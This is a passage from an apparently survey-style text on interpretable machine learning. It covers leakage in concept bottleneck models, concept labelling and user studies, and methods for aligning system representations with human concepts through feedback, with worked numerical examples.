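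Leakage has a formal definition. Let C be the true concept, Ĉ the model's value for it and Y the correct answer. A concept leaks information about the task if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the digit experiment I(C; Y) is zero, because C never varies. Concepts can also leak information about each other, when the model's value for one reveals more about another than the true value would.

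In a second experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues left one relevant concept out of the model. The correct answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the model had places for only two. When those two disagree, the third decides the answer, so a predictor given only the true values of those two has to guess in half of all cases. This limits its score to 0.875, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained model scored 0.999 because it had passed information about the third concept through the places reserved for the other two.

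### Proposed cures

Training the encoder before it had any information about the task did not prevent this problem in the digit model. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried adding an unnamed place for whatever the named concepts missed, but the missing concept did not reliably end up there. Removing the correlations between concept values failed too, because two values can be uncorrelated and still carry information about each other.

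Rounding every concept to yes or no is more effective. In the filter, 0.02 and 0.2 would both become 0. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tests this on data whose concepts have nothing to do with the answer. The model was highly accurate with unrounded values, which could only be due to leakage, and its accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should, once the values were rounded. But a large set of yes/no values can still encode extra information, since twenty of them can distinguish about a million inputs. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digits.

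Developers can at least measure leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) proposed separate scores for leakage about the answer and leakage between concepts. It applied them to concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single value. These models let information about the answer through by design, but they turned out to leak information between concepts as well.

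### In defence of leakage

Reducing leakage can make a model less accurate, because the leaked information is often useful. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete in practice, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it supplies information the named concepts lack and still lets users change each named concept.

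To encourage this, training includes an extra penalty,

λ × L(*f*(*g*(**x** | C := **c**)), *y*),

where L is the error in the answer, *y* the correct answer and *g*(**x** | C := **c**) the encoder's output after every named concept has been set to its true value **c**. The predictor therefore practises on corrected concepts, which teaches it to respond to corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested the penalty on the bird task with only 22 named concepts. A model with 500 additional unnamed values identified 73% of the birds correctly, compared with 48% for an independently trained model without them. It detected the named concepts about as well as the other model and also responded well to corrections. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five values with the largest weights for each species, compared with only 2.0 without the penalty.

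These results are good evidence that a leaky model can accept corrections, but they are less reassuring about its explanations. Suppose the filter adds an unnamed remainder *r* to its score, and *r* is 1.5 for a message with a link to a fake login page. If none of the three named concepts is present, the recipient sees three zeros and a flag. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions when its concepts are incomplete. But a model without leakage computes its answer from the named concepts alone, so they fully explain the answer, even if it is a bad one. A developer who prefers the more accurate model could at least display the remainder, for example as "other patterns: +1.5". Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that unnamed information may include shortcuts that fail in new conditions.

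### Who labels the concepts?

The bird collection has 112 attributes and 11,788 photographs, which makes about 1.3 million labels. Few fields have a comparable set of labels, so developers increasingly get them from vision-language models, which connect pictures with text. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares the labels from three such models with the reference labels of three collections. The table gives precision (the share of a model's labels that are right) followed by recall (the share of the true labels that it finds), both averaged over concepts.

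| Labelling model | Computer-generated shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

The shapes are the easiest for a person, who only has to name colours and forms. Debole and colleagues suspect that the models did badly because the pictures look unlike their training photographs. The models were fairly small, and current ones would probably do better, at a higher cost.

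Users may not notice bad labels, because the answers can still be good. One bottleneck model trained with CLIP scored 0.96 out of 1 at spotting a red pill among the shapes, but only 0.31 for the accuracy of its concepts. A model trained on the reference labels scored 0.99 on both. But training on reference labels didn't prevent leakage. Models trained that way leaked about as much as one of the CLIP-trained models on the faces, and leaked the most on the birds.

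A compromise is to have experts label a small part of the data. In *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), a statistical model extends the experts' labels to other pictures that the vision-language model represents similarly. With expert labels for as little as 1% of the data, the method produced more accurate concepts than the vision-language model alone.

Some concepts are hard to detect. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found that image models recognised bathrooms more easily than toilets, showers or bathtubs. If an explanation cites a bathtub as the reason a model recognised a bathroom, the model may have recognised the room from other features.

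### Bottlenecks for text

Bottlenecks suit language models that sort texts into classes. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) build them without concept labels. They start with an ordinary classifier, the teacher, and the features of a sparse autoencoder. In each round, they find inputs on which the bottleneck still disagrees with the teacher, identify the words or image regions that only the teacher uses, and add the feature that best accounts for the difference. They tested the method on six image datasets and two text datasets, including news articles sorted by topic. It needed far fewer concepts than similar methods and stayed close to the teacher's accuracy.

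The features get their names last. Because only a few dozen remain, a person can check each name, which would be impractical for the thousands in the original set. But a feature chosen because it helps the classifier may not have a good name.

A chatbot is harder to fit with a bottleneck because it chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, and a few dozen concepts could hardly represent the grammar, facts and style that the choice depends on. Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, are easier because they produce a single number.

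### What happened when people used them

Until recently, there was little evidence on whether models that decide through named concepts help users make decisions. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, with help from a model much like the invented filter. Its six concepts included time pressure and requests to open an attachment. In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed, using concepts such as "striped chest" and "white throat".

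Bogani and colleagues assigned people to one of four conditions: no support, the model's answer only, the answer with its concepts, or the answer with concepts they could switch on and off, with the answer updating after each change. Each person judged ten items and received no feedback. The model was right on eight of them.

| Task | No support | Answer only | Answer and concepts | Answer and editable concepts |
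|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

With emails, all three supported groups did significantly better than the unsupported group but did not differ significantly from each other. With sparrows, both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the unsupported group. The group that saw only the answer did not, but its 79% was not significantly below the concept groups' 82% and 83%. So concepts, editable or not, did not significantly improve overall accuracy compared with the answer alone in either task. The model by itself would have scored 80%, so even the best group scored only about three points higher.

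Concepts could be most valuable when the model is wrong, because they give the user a chance to notice. On emails the model misjudged, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer. This difference was just significant (p = 0.047, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The group with editable concepts did not differ significantly from either. On sparrows the model misjudged, no differences between groups were significant. The published figures imply that unsupported people were right about 70% of the time on these birds, compared with 60% for people with editable concepts and roughly 50–55% for the other two groups. If that pattern is real, the concepts did little to stop people from accepting the model's mistakes. When the model was right, people were right 90% of the time with visible concepts and 89% with editable ones, compared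 with 74% for unsupported people.

### Who corrected the concepts?

About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did so (31 of 87 in the email task and 30 of 86 in the sparrow task). When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, the editing group's accuracy in the sparrow task rose to 86%, significantly above the answer-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). The claim that editable concepts help more than an answer alone rests largely on this comparison, which is fragile because it compares the more active members of one group with everybody in another, and active people may be more careful in general. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion brought no comparable gain in the email task. That makes self-selection a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, since care may matter more for unfamiliar birds than for emails.

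People mostly made sensible corrections. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong and 5% of those it got right. They judged 88% of the birds correctly when they changed something and 79% when they did not, a significant difference that remained after the exclusion. In the email task, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones, but their accuracy was nearly the same whether they changed something (82%) or not (83%).

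Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when the task is difficult and the concepts are easy to recognise. This is plausible, but the two tasks differed in both respects, so we can't tell from the experiments which one mattered. The email concepts were also less clear-cut. Two of the researchers labelled the items independently and agreed on 90% of the labels for the birds and 74% for the emails. The email model was also bad at detecting some of its concepts. In tests it classified 92% of emails correctly but found only 7% of the requests to open an attachment and 24% of the requests for a reply. The attachment box that participants saw would therefore usually have been grey, even when the email asked them to open an attachment.

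The display also left out the strength of each detection. Each box was either blue or grey, but the model used the strengths, so two emails with identical boxes could get different answers. The instructions mentioned this.

Seeing or editing concepts did not significantly change people's overall trust in the model in either task. When people who never edited anything were excluded, one of the eight questions about trust showed a difference. Those who had edited concepts agreed less than the answer-only group that the system could outperform a human novice, with median ratings of 3.5 against 4 for emails and 4 against 5 for sparrows. The mistakes they had found gave them some reason to agree less. The only significant difference in people's confidence in their own judgements was in the sparrow task, where those who could edit concepts were more confident than those with no support.

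In an exploratory analysis, wrong concepts made people more inclined to reject a correct answer about a sparrow if they could only view the concepts than if they could edit them. The difference between the groups was significant, but the trend within either group was not.

### How many concepts can people handle?

Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six concepts partly because of the earlier study by Ramaswamy and colleagues. In that study, 125 people marked which concepts from a list were present in each photograph. Each explanation converted the marks into scores for four possible answers, and people then guessed which answer the model had given. A comparison group saw ten example pictures for each answer instead.

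| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Model's answer predicted | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 72% | 65% | 17 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61% | 63% | 28 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 57% | 64% | 46 seconds |
| Example pictures | – | 60% | 12 seconds |

With longer lists, people took more time and missed more of the concepts that were present. They predicted the model's output no better than with eight concepts, and barely better than people who saw only examples. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend at most 32 concepts, mainly because 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 and only 6% preferred 64.

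This limit conflicts with the need for complete lists. The bird task has 112 attributes, and some bottleneck models use up to ten thousand. A developer who cuts the list to eight is more likely to omit something important, which either lowers accuracy or makes leakage more likely. Stammer and colleagues partly address this by training the predictor to work with any number of concepts from the top of an ordered list. It stops as soon as it is confident enough, so easy inputs need only a few concepts, and the user has a short explanation to read even if the full list is longer.

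### Can AI systems judge the explanations?

User studies are slow and expensive, so it would help if AI systems could replace the human participants. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,700 human judgements on 900 pairs of explanations from bottleneck models. Three people saw each pair with the picture and the correct answer, and chose the more useful explanation or declared a tie. All three agreed on only 31% of the pairs, and on 12% each person gave a different answer.

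Five small AI models then scored each explanation from 1 to 9, and the researchers added up the scores. Where people had a clear preference, the panel's ranking matched it 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On pairs where people were unanimous, the panel matched them 83% of the time. The best single model reached 63%. The panel's figures may be slightly too high, since Karadag and colleagues chose the scale and the method of combining scores by how well they matched the same human judgements.

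Such a panel could help developers discard explanations that most people would find poor. It cannot replace an experiment like that of Bogani and colleagues, because it predicts which explanation people will prefer, which depends on how plausible the explanation seems. A leaky model could score well by listing concepts that suit the picture, regardless of what information the concepts' values carried.

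## How can human feedback give people and a system a shared representation?

In a concept bottleneck model, developers fix the meaning of each concept before anyone uses the system. A user can change "time pressure" from 1 to 0 for one message, but the encoder will make the same mistake on the next similar message. Suppose the training labels count every request for a same-day reply as time pressure. A journalist who gets dozens of these a day would call few of them urgent, while an archivist might call them all urgent. No single mapping from messages to "time pressure" suits both, and correcting one value at a time doesn't train the encoder to match either person's meaning.

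Bobu (2023), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, describes the same problem in robots that work around people. What counts as "close" to someone depends on the person and the situation, so designers can't list in advance everything that will matter. Gaps in the list distort what the robot learns later. If a robot has no measure of personal space and its user pushes its arm away, it may treat the push as a correction to something it does measure, such as the angle of the mug, and spill the coffee. The email filter could go wrong in the same way. If a recipient keeps releasing messages about one project, a filter with only three concepts can only change their weights. It might give attachment requests less weight and then let through ones from strangers.

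### A joint search

Bobu therefore treats alignment as a joint search for a common representation, in which people teach the system what matters to them instead of only supplying data. Let φ_H(s) be the numbers that would describe how a person represents a situation s, and φ_R(s) the numbers the system computes for it. Their alignment is

−min_F Σ ‖F φ_R(s) − φ_H(s)‖² − λ × (number of entries in φ_R),

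where F is a table of weights that translates the system's numbers into the person's, and the sum runs over situations. The first term measures how well the best translation works. The second penalises extra numbers, because they may record coincidences that have nothing to do with the task.

Suppose a person would rate the urgency of three messages as 0, 1 and 2, and λ is 0.1.

| What the system computes | Best translation | Squared error | Alignment |
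|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline score: 0, 2, 4 | Halve it | 0 | −0.1 |
| The same score, and whether the message is long: 1, 0, 1 | Halve the score, ignore the length | 0 | −0.2 |
| Only whether the message is long: 1, 0, 1 | Leave it unchanged | 3 | −3.1 |

Bobu restricts F to weighted sums because a more complicated translation would take many more labelled examples to learn. A simple translation also lets the system explain itself by showing people examples labelled with its current estimate of how those people would represent them. A recipient who saw a list of messages ranked by estimated urgency would notice at once that "any time today" was too high.

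Bobu offers no practical way to solve this problem fully. One obstacle is that researchers cannot observe a person's φ_H directly and have to infer it from feedback. The formula also adjusts only the system's representation, although people's ideas of what matters may change as they learn how a system behaves.

### Which two are alike?

One kind of feedback doesn't require people to name any concepts. A researcher shows them three items and asks which two are most alike, or equivalently which is the odd one out. Take these messages:

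- A: "Reply by noon."
- B: "I need this today."
- C: "Here are today's minutes."

B and C share a word, but someone who cares about urgency would pair A with B. If s(A, B) is the similarity of the system's representations of A and B, a softmax over the three similarities gives the probability of that choice:

P(A and B) = exp s(A, B) / [exp s(A, B) + exp s(A, C) + exp s(B, C)].

With similarities of 1 for A and B, 0 for A and C, and 2 for B and C, this probability, P, is only 24%. Training minimises −log P, which moves A and B together and the other pairs apart.

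Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, used such questions to teach a robot arm, with a slightly different objective called a triplet loss. If *d* is the squared distance between two representations, the loss for A is

max(*d*(A, B) − *d*(A, C) + α, 0),

and a second term swaps A and B. The softmax always rewards further separation, whereas this loss falls to zero once the odd one out is farther away by a margin of α.

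In simulation, each of the arm's movements was described by 2,037 numbers, and a simulated person cared about four features, such as the distance from a laptop. With enough answers (the tests used up to 1,000), the learned representation predicted those features better than one trained on the same number of preferences. An untrained network often did better than networks trained on preferences. A preference reflects both what a person notices and what they want in one task, so a network trained on preferences can pick up accidental patterns and miss features that the task didn't involve.

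The study with real people was smaller and showed a weaker effect. Ten people, most with a technical background, each answered 100 similarity questions about a robot arm moving near a table and a laptop. They then stated 100 preferences for an assigned situation, such as smoke in the kitchen that required the robot to stay high above the table. The learned representation predicted the two relevant features about twice as well as an untrained network. It also helped predict the preferences of people whose similarity answers were not used in training, which suggests that a group can share the work of teaching.

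However, the researchers had told participants which two features mattered, and they admit that this almost "engineered" the participants' representation. The study shows that a robot can recover two features people already have in mind, but not that it can discover what people would notice unprompted. Some participants also found it hard to choose when one pair of movements matched in height and another pair in distance from the laptop. The same difficulty would arise with emails, since a message may resemble one email in urgency and another in sender.

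### Teaching one concept at a time

People who can name the concept they want to teach can give more direct feedback. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) asked people for "feature traces", sequences in which one feature steadily decreases. To teach a robot about distance from a laptop, a person holds its arm directly above the laptop and then moves it away. To teach the email filter about urgency, someone could write five versions of a request, with the deadline changing from "in ten minutes" to "by noon", "today", "this week" and finally "whenever you like". The order supplies ten comparisons, one for each pair of versions, and nobody has to put a number on how urgent each one is.

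For two versions *s* and *s′*, with *s* earlier in the trace, the probability that the system ranks them correctly is

P = exp φ(*s*) / [exp φ(*s*) + exp φ(*s′*)],

where φ is the feature it is learning. Training minimises −log P over all the pairs. In the study φ is a neural network, but a weighted sum, φ = **w**·**x**, is enough to show one update by hand.

Suppose the activation is (3, 1) for "by noon" and (1, 2) for "this week", and the weights start at (0, 0). Both versions then score 0, so P is 0.5. Each update adds

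step size × (1 − P) × (difference between the activations)

to the weights. With a step size of 0.5, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × (2, −1) = (0.5, −0.25). "By noon" now scores 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.25 = 1.25, "this week" scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and P rises to 0.78. The next update from this pair will be less than half as large, because 1 − P has fallen from 0.5 to 0.22.

A loss term that only enforces order would allow one trace to run from 5 down to 3 and another from 2 down to 0. A second term therefore pulls all traces towards a common starting value and a common end value. People can also mark a trace as starting only partway up the scale.

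Non-experts could teach features in this way, although because of the pandemic they used a simulated arm online. When the robot learned a task using taught features, it mostly did better than a system that learned the features and the task together from demonstrations. The advantage was less clear when novices taught the features.

A comparative phrase gives the same kind of information as one step of a trace. If a user reads two messages and remarks that the second is "less urgent", the system can treat the phrase as a direction from the first to the second. Let **t** be a vector for the phrase. Training raises

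P(phrase fits) = 1 / (1 + exp(−**t** · [φ(second) − φ(first)])),

where φ is now a whole list of numbers for each message. The phrase is more informative than "I prefer the second", because it names the respect in which the messages differ. But it gives no amount, and the messages usually differ in other respects too. If every less urgent message in the data is also more polite, the direction for "less urgent" will partly stand for politeness. The remedy is the same as for concept activation vectors: collect examples in which the two come apart.

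*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) points out that earlier systems of this kind were limited to features defined by hand or simple inputs such as positions. It instead uses people's preferences to align a robot's representation of images.

### When the user supplies a missing concept

Somebody has to notice that a concept is missing before anyone can teach it. In the trace study, a robot can detect this from a person's push. It computes the least effort that would have changed its known features in the same way, and its confidence in those features is proportional to

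1 / (‖actual push‖² − ‖most efficient push‖²).

If the two squares are 25 and 24, the result is 1, and the known features explain the push well. If they are 25 and 1, the result is 0.04. The person pushed much harder than necessary to change anything the robot measures, so they were probably trying to change something else. When confidence falls below a threshold, the robot asks for traces of the missing feature, adds it with a weight of zero, and then uses the original push to adjust the weight.

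The filter could do something similar when no change to its weights explains why the recipient keeps releasing certain messages. It could prompt the recipient to say what those messages have in common, and the recipient might answer "the Lisbon project" and mark some examples. The recipient would then be supplying both the term and its meaning.

If the developers add the new concept to the filter's formula, the explanation "This passed because it concerns the Lisbon project" can be true in the same way as a statement about time pressure. If they only train a probe for the concept on a finished filter, they would have to test that explanation by changing the message or the activation, as with any other probe.

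*Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu and Peng, 2022) warns that it is difficult in practice to detect when a robot's representation is missing a concept. A clumsy push can look like a sign of a missing concept, while a very flexible representation can explain almost any push, so nothing appears to be missing until several pushes contradict each other.

### Pairing measures with descriptions

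When people have already described many items, researchers can use the descriptions directly. They put activations and descriptions into one space and train it so that each activation is closest to its own description. For a batch of messages, the contrastive loss for activation *i* is

−log [exp s(*i*, *i*) / Σ_j exp s(*i*, *j*)],

where s(*i*, *j*) is the similarity between activation *i* and description *j*. CLIP, one of the models that labelled concepts in the bottleneck studies, learned to connect pictures and captions with a loss of this kind.

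The loss rewards only the information needed to pick the right description from the batch. If the batch contains a contract request, a lunch invitation and a newsletter, the topic is enough, and the shared space doesn't need to represent urgency. Natural language autoencoders had the same problem, because a description can identify a conversation and still get its facts wrong. For the shared space to represent urgency, the batch should include several copies of the contract request with different deadlines.

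*Latent Space Alignment Using Adversarially Guided Self-Play* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2022) studies how one agent can learn another's representations from very few examples, sometimes only eight. Each agent has an encoder, which turns an input into a short code, and a classifier, which turns the code into an answer. The new agent learns to match its partner's codes on examples that pair an input with the partner's code for it. It also trains against a second network that tries to tell its codes from the partner's, which forces it to produce codes of the same general kind. The second network needs only the partner's codes, which are often easier to collect than pairs.

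There are two ways to measure the result. The semantic measure compares the codes themselves:

−(average squared distance between the two agents' codes for the same input) / (average squared distance for random pairs of inputs).

A score of 0 means the codes are identical, and −1 means they are no closer than chance. The pragmatic measure is the number of right answers one agent's classifier gives when it receives the other agent's codes. Only the pragmatic measure works with people, because nobody can extract a person's code.

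In one experiment, crowd workers and a machine used points on a plane as a code for recognising handwritten digits. The workers either chose which of five points would make the machine give the right answer, or saw a point and named the digit.

| How the agent learned its codes | People picked the right point | People named the right digit |
|---|---|---|
| New method, with points grouped by digit | 68% | 52% |
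| Earlier method, with the same groups | 26% | 33% |
| New method, with points grouped as odd or even | 34% | 30% |
| Network designed to be interpretable | 53% | 30% |
| No alignment | 33% | 24% |

Guessing would give 20% in the first column and 10% in the second. The third row shows that a representation can be easy to understand and still unsuitable for the task. Most people can tell odd numbers from even ones, but they can't use a map of odd and even digits to identify which digit a point represents. The same map worked well when people had to judge only whether a digit was odd or even, and they read it correctly 82% of the time.

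Each figure comes from just 50 to 130 answers, and the 68% was significantly higher than the rest only by a lenient standard (p < 0.1). More importantly, the researchers designed the "human" groupings themselves, so the experiment tests whether laypeople can learn to use groupings made for them. That is useful for designing a display but doesn't show how laypeople represent digits.

### Optimising for the decision

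So far the aim has been to match people's representations. Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, looked instead for whatever representation leads people to decide well. If *x* is a case, φ(*x*) what the system shows, *h* the person's decision and *y* the right answer, training minimises

Σ error(*y*, *h*(φ(*x*))).

Gradients can't pass through a person, so the researchers train a small network, ĥ, to imitate people's decisions. They alternate between collecting decisions to update ĥ and using ĥ to improve the display. ĥ only has to be accurate enough on displays similar to the current one to show which changes would help.

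In the first experiment, each case was a cloud of points in three dimensions that formed an X or an O when seen from the right angle. Twelve computer science students classified flat pictures of the clouds, and the system adjusted the viewing angle between rounds. Their average accuracy rose from 68% in the first round to 91% in the fifth, without any feedback on their answers. The system could start from an angle at which the picture contained enough information for a machine classifier to be right every time, but people saw only a jumble.

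In the second experiment, crowd workers decided whether to approve real loan applications, with help from an algorithmic assistant represented by a realistic-looking face. The face could vary in qualities such as happiness, trustworthiness and apparent age, and the system learned from about 6,000 decisions which face to show for each application. People were right 57.5% of the time without advice and 69% with the trained faces, almost as often as people who saw a numerical prediction. The machine alone was right 73% of the time.

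Accuracy fell when the researchers swapped faces among applications with the same predicted decision, so the faces conveyed more than "approve" or "reject". A simple formula could recover much of the variation in interest rates from the face's settings, but nothing about the applicant's debt relative to income. Of the people who saw faces, 83% reported using the application data at least as much as the advice, compared with 47% of those who saw a prediction.

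This representation is useful, but it isn't an explanation. If an applicant asked why a lender had refused a loan, "the assistant looked less trustworthy" would not help them much. The loan officer also couldn't check whether the assistant's expression reflected the interest rate or something irrelevant. Hilgard and colleagues also recognise the danger that a method that learns what moves people towards good decisions could be used to move them towards decisions that suit the system's owner.

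Their third experiment is the best evidence for taking the person's decision into account. In it, doctors know how long a patient waited before coming to hospital, but the system doesn't. The model that is most accurate on its own uses race and income as partial substitutes for the waiting time. In a simulation where doctors always added their own knowledge, that model led to 67% accuracy because the model and the doctors both counted the waiting time. A model trained to account for the doctors' contribution led to 100% accuracy. The simulated doctors were formulas, and real ones are less predictable, but it is still true that what a system should show depends on what its user already knows.

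### Concepts learned with a psychiatrist

Shared concepts suit medical records because clinicians think in terms of conditions, while the records contain thousands of codes for diagnoses, drugs and tests. *Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations* presents a system that builds these concepts with a clinician. Each concept is a list of codes and a threshold. For example, a patient counts as having insomnia if the record contains enough entries for "other insomnia" or the drug trazodone.

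The clinician starts each list with a code or two. The system then finds the codes that would most improve its predictions and proposes the one the clinician seems most likely to accept, based on earlier answers about similar codes. The clinician accepts or rejects it, and the cycle repeats. Neither side could easily build the list alone. For example, adding "major depression" to the concept of anxiety might improve predictions, but the concept would no longer mean anxiety.

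The task was to predict which patients with depression would receive an atypical antipsychotic within a year of their first antidepressant. In tests with simulated users, who accepted exactly the codes on a list prepared beforehand, the learned concepts were right 81% of the time after ten proposals each, compared with 71% for the best competing method. Predictions made from these readable concepts were right only 60% of the time, compared with 67% for the best opaque model.

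The only real user was one psychiatrist, who found most decisions "almost instantaneous". The exceptions were codes clearly related to a concept but not part of it, such as group psychotherapy for anxiety and type 2 diabetes for being overweight. In the final model, the concept "overweight" includes obesity, but also high blood lipids, a glucose test, two codes for type 2 diabetes and a diabetes drug. A slim patient with several diabetes entries would therefore count as overweight. Although a clinician approved every item, the name no longer describes every patient the model applies it to. A colleague who saw only the name would be misled, but one who opened the list could see the problem.

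### When the system explains itself back

In all these designs, the person teaches the system. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, added communication from the system to the person. In their online game, three robot scouts cross a dangerous map while pursuing four goals: saving time, exploring, investigating suspicious devices and collecting resources. Only the human commander knows how much each goal matters. The scouts propose routes, the commander accepts or rejects them, and the scouts update their estimate of the commander's values.

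The scouts learn from each response in two ways. An accepted route probably fits the commander's values better than a rejected one. A helpful commander chooses the response that will teach the scouts most, so the scouts can also learn from the responses the commander could have given but didn't.

The researchers randomly divided 135 people into three equal groups. The first saw only the proposals. The second also saw a brief reason, such as a route being among the best for saving time. The third saw the proposals, the brief reason and a fuller explanation, which included what the route would sacrifice and how the scouts' estimate of the commander's values had changed.

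| | Proposals only | Brief reason | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouts' ranking of the goals against the true ranking (Kendall's τ) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Did people's estimates of the scouts' values improve during the game? | No | Yes | Yes, and they were the most accurate |

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.2 means the scouts put 60% of the pairs of goals in the right order, and 0.5 means 75%.

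The scouts in all three groups learned by the same method, so the explanations must have improved the scouts' estimates by changing what people taught them. A commander who can see that the scouts overvalue resources knows which proposals to reject. The brief and full explanations did not differ significantly in how much they improved the estimates, perhaps because people could only accept or reject three routes, which left little room to express a finer understanding. The full explanations did give people a more accurate picture of the scouts.

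The groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the scouts. Yuan and colleagues suggest this was because the scouts always reached their destination eventually, so people had little reason to distrust them. The game also assigned each commander a set of values and displayed it on the screen. In ordinary life, people may not know exactly how much they value time over thoroughness, and an explanation could change those values as well as the feedback they give.

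The same idea would suit the email filter. After a few corrections, it could display the message "Your corrections suggest that attachment requests worry you more than deadlines." A recipient who disagreed could correct this inference directly, before the wrong weights caused more mistakes.

### Reward models with named concepts

Developers also use human feedback to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write answers that score highly. An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, so developers can't tell from the score whether people preferred an answer for being correct or for being long.

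Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, compute the reward from ten named concepts, including helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and safety:

reward = **w**(prompt) · **c**(prompt, answer).

The concept scores **c** describe the answer, and the weights **w** depend on the question. Suppose one answer scores 0.5 higher than another on correctness and 1 lower on readability. For a medical question, with weights of 3 for correctness and 1 for readability, the first answer's reward is 0.5 higher, and the logistic function converts this difference into a 62% chance that people will prefer it. For a bedtime story, with the weights reversed, the first answer's reward is 2.5 lower and the chance is 8%.

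Asking for all ten labels on every pair of answers would be expensive, so the system requests labels on which plausible versions of the model disagree. If two versions both give a 50% chance that the first answer is more helpful, a label should do little to show which version is right. If one gives 95% and the other 5%, a label would provide about 0.7 bits of information about which is right. This strategy improved the accuracy of the concepts faster than requesting labels at random.

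The model predicted preferences about equally well whichever strategy was used to choose the labels. A developer who checked only whether it predicted people's choices would have missed the difference in its concepts, a problem bottleneck models share. The labels also came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, instead of people. The study shows how to learn a given notion of helpfulness efficiently, but not whether that notion matches what people mean by the word, which is still untested.

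### Do people reward what sounds right?

People are the authority on what they mean by "urgent", but they can't tell whether urgency caused a flag because they can't see inside the filter. Feedback that works well for defining a concept can therefore do harm when developers use it to explain what caused a flag. If they trained an explainer on users' ratings, it might learn to attribute every flag to an unfamiliar sender, since people would believe that explanation most readily.

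The loan experiment suggests that people may readily follow a signal without knowing whether it means anything. In the first round, before any training, the faces were arbitrary. People who saw them made worse decisions than people who had no advice, so they had evidently given the faces some weight.

Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2025), in *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning*, take the judgement about the model away from people. Their method searches for concepts that matter to an image classifier, including ones nobody would think to test:

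1. A program that answers questions about pictures supplies about 20 starting words for a class such as "zebra".
2. A learning agent picks one of the words, and an image generator produces a set of pictures from it.
3. The method splits the pictures at random into two groups and computes a TCAV score for each, which is the share of zebra photographs whose "zebra" output would rise in the direction of that concept.
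4. The generator trains to prefer the group with the higher score.
5. The cycle repeats until the score passes a threshold, typically 0.7.

Ordinary preference training has the same structure, except that a person chooses between the groups. Taparia and colleagues use the TCAV score instead because it is hard to collect a general enough set of human preferences about explanations. A more basic reason to use the score is that a person can judge which group looks more like stripes but can't know which group the classifier responds to.

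However, the method treats any concept with a high TCAV score as explanatory, even though TCAV scores are unstable and ignore the size of a concept's effect. Some of the generator's "preferences" are therefore probably noise. A generator trained to raise the score may also produce pictures that exploit these weaknesses, or pictures in which people recognise no concept.

The natural reply is to combine human feedback with feedback derived from the model, and how they are combined matters. Here are three made-up candidates for explaining the email filter's flags.

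| Candidate concept | People who find it convincing | Flags that disappear without it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad spelling | 90% | 0% |
| Time pressure | 80% | 40% |
| An odd mixture of brackets and greetings | 10% | 45% |

If the developers relied on human feedback alone, they would choose bad spelling, which is false. If they relied on the model's behaviour alone, they would choose the mixture, which hardly anyone would understand. Adding the two columns puts time pressure first, with 120, but it also ranks bad spelling (90) above the mixture (55), because a false concept can still get a high total if it is popular enough. It is safer to first discard every concept that doesn't match the model's behaviour, then ask people which of the remaining ones they understand. The developers would still need some way to tell users about the mixture, which accounts for more flags than time pressure does.

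The psychiatrist's system follows this order by picking the most predictive codes first and then the most intuitive of those. However, it tests whether a code predicts the outcome, not whether an existing model uses it. The robot scouts are a closer match. Players rated each explanation, and the system used the ratings to choose what to show next. The content came from the scouts' actual estimates, so the ratings could change only the selection and the format.

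A system that selects true statements by popularity can still mislead by omission. If players had disliked reading about what a route would sacrifice, the scouts might have learned to mention only its advantages. The players who saw both advantages and sacrifices understood the scouts best.

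## How should a system put its uncertainty into words?

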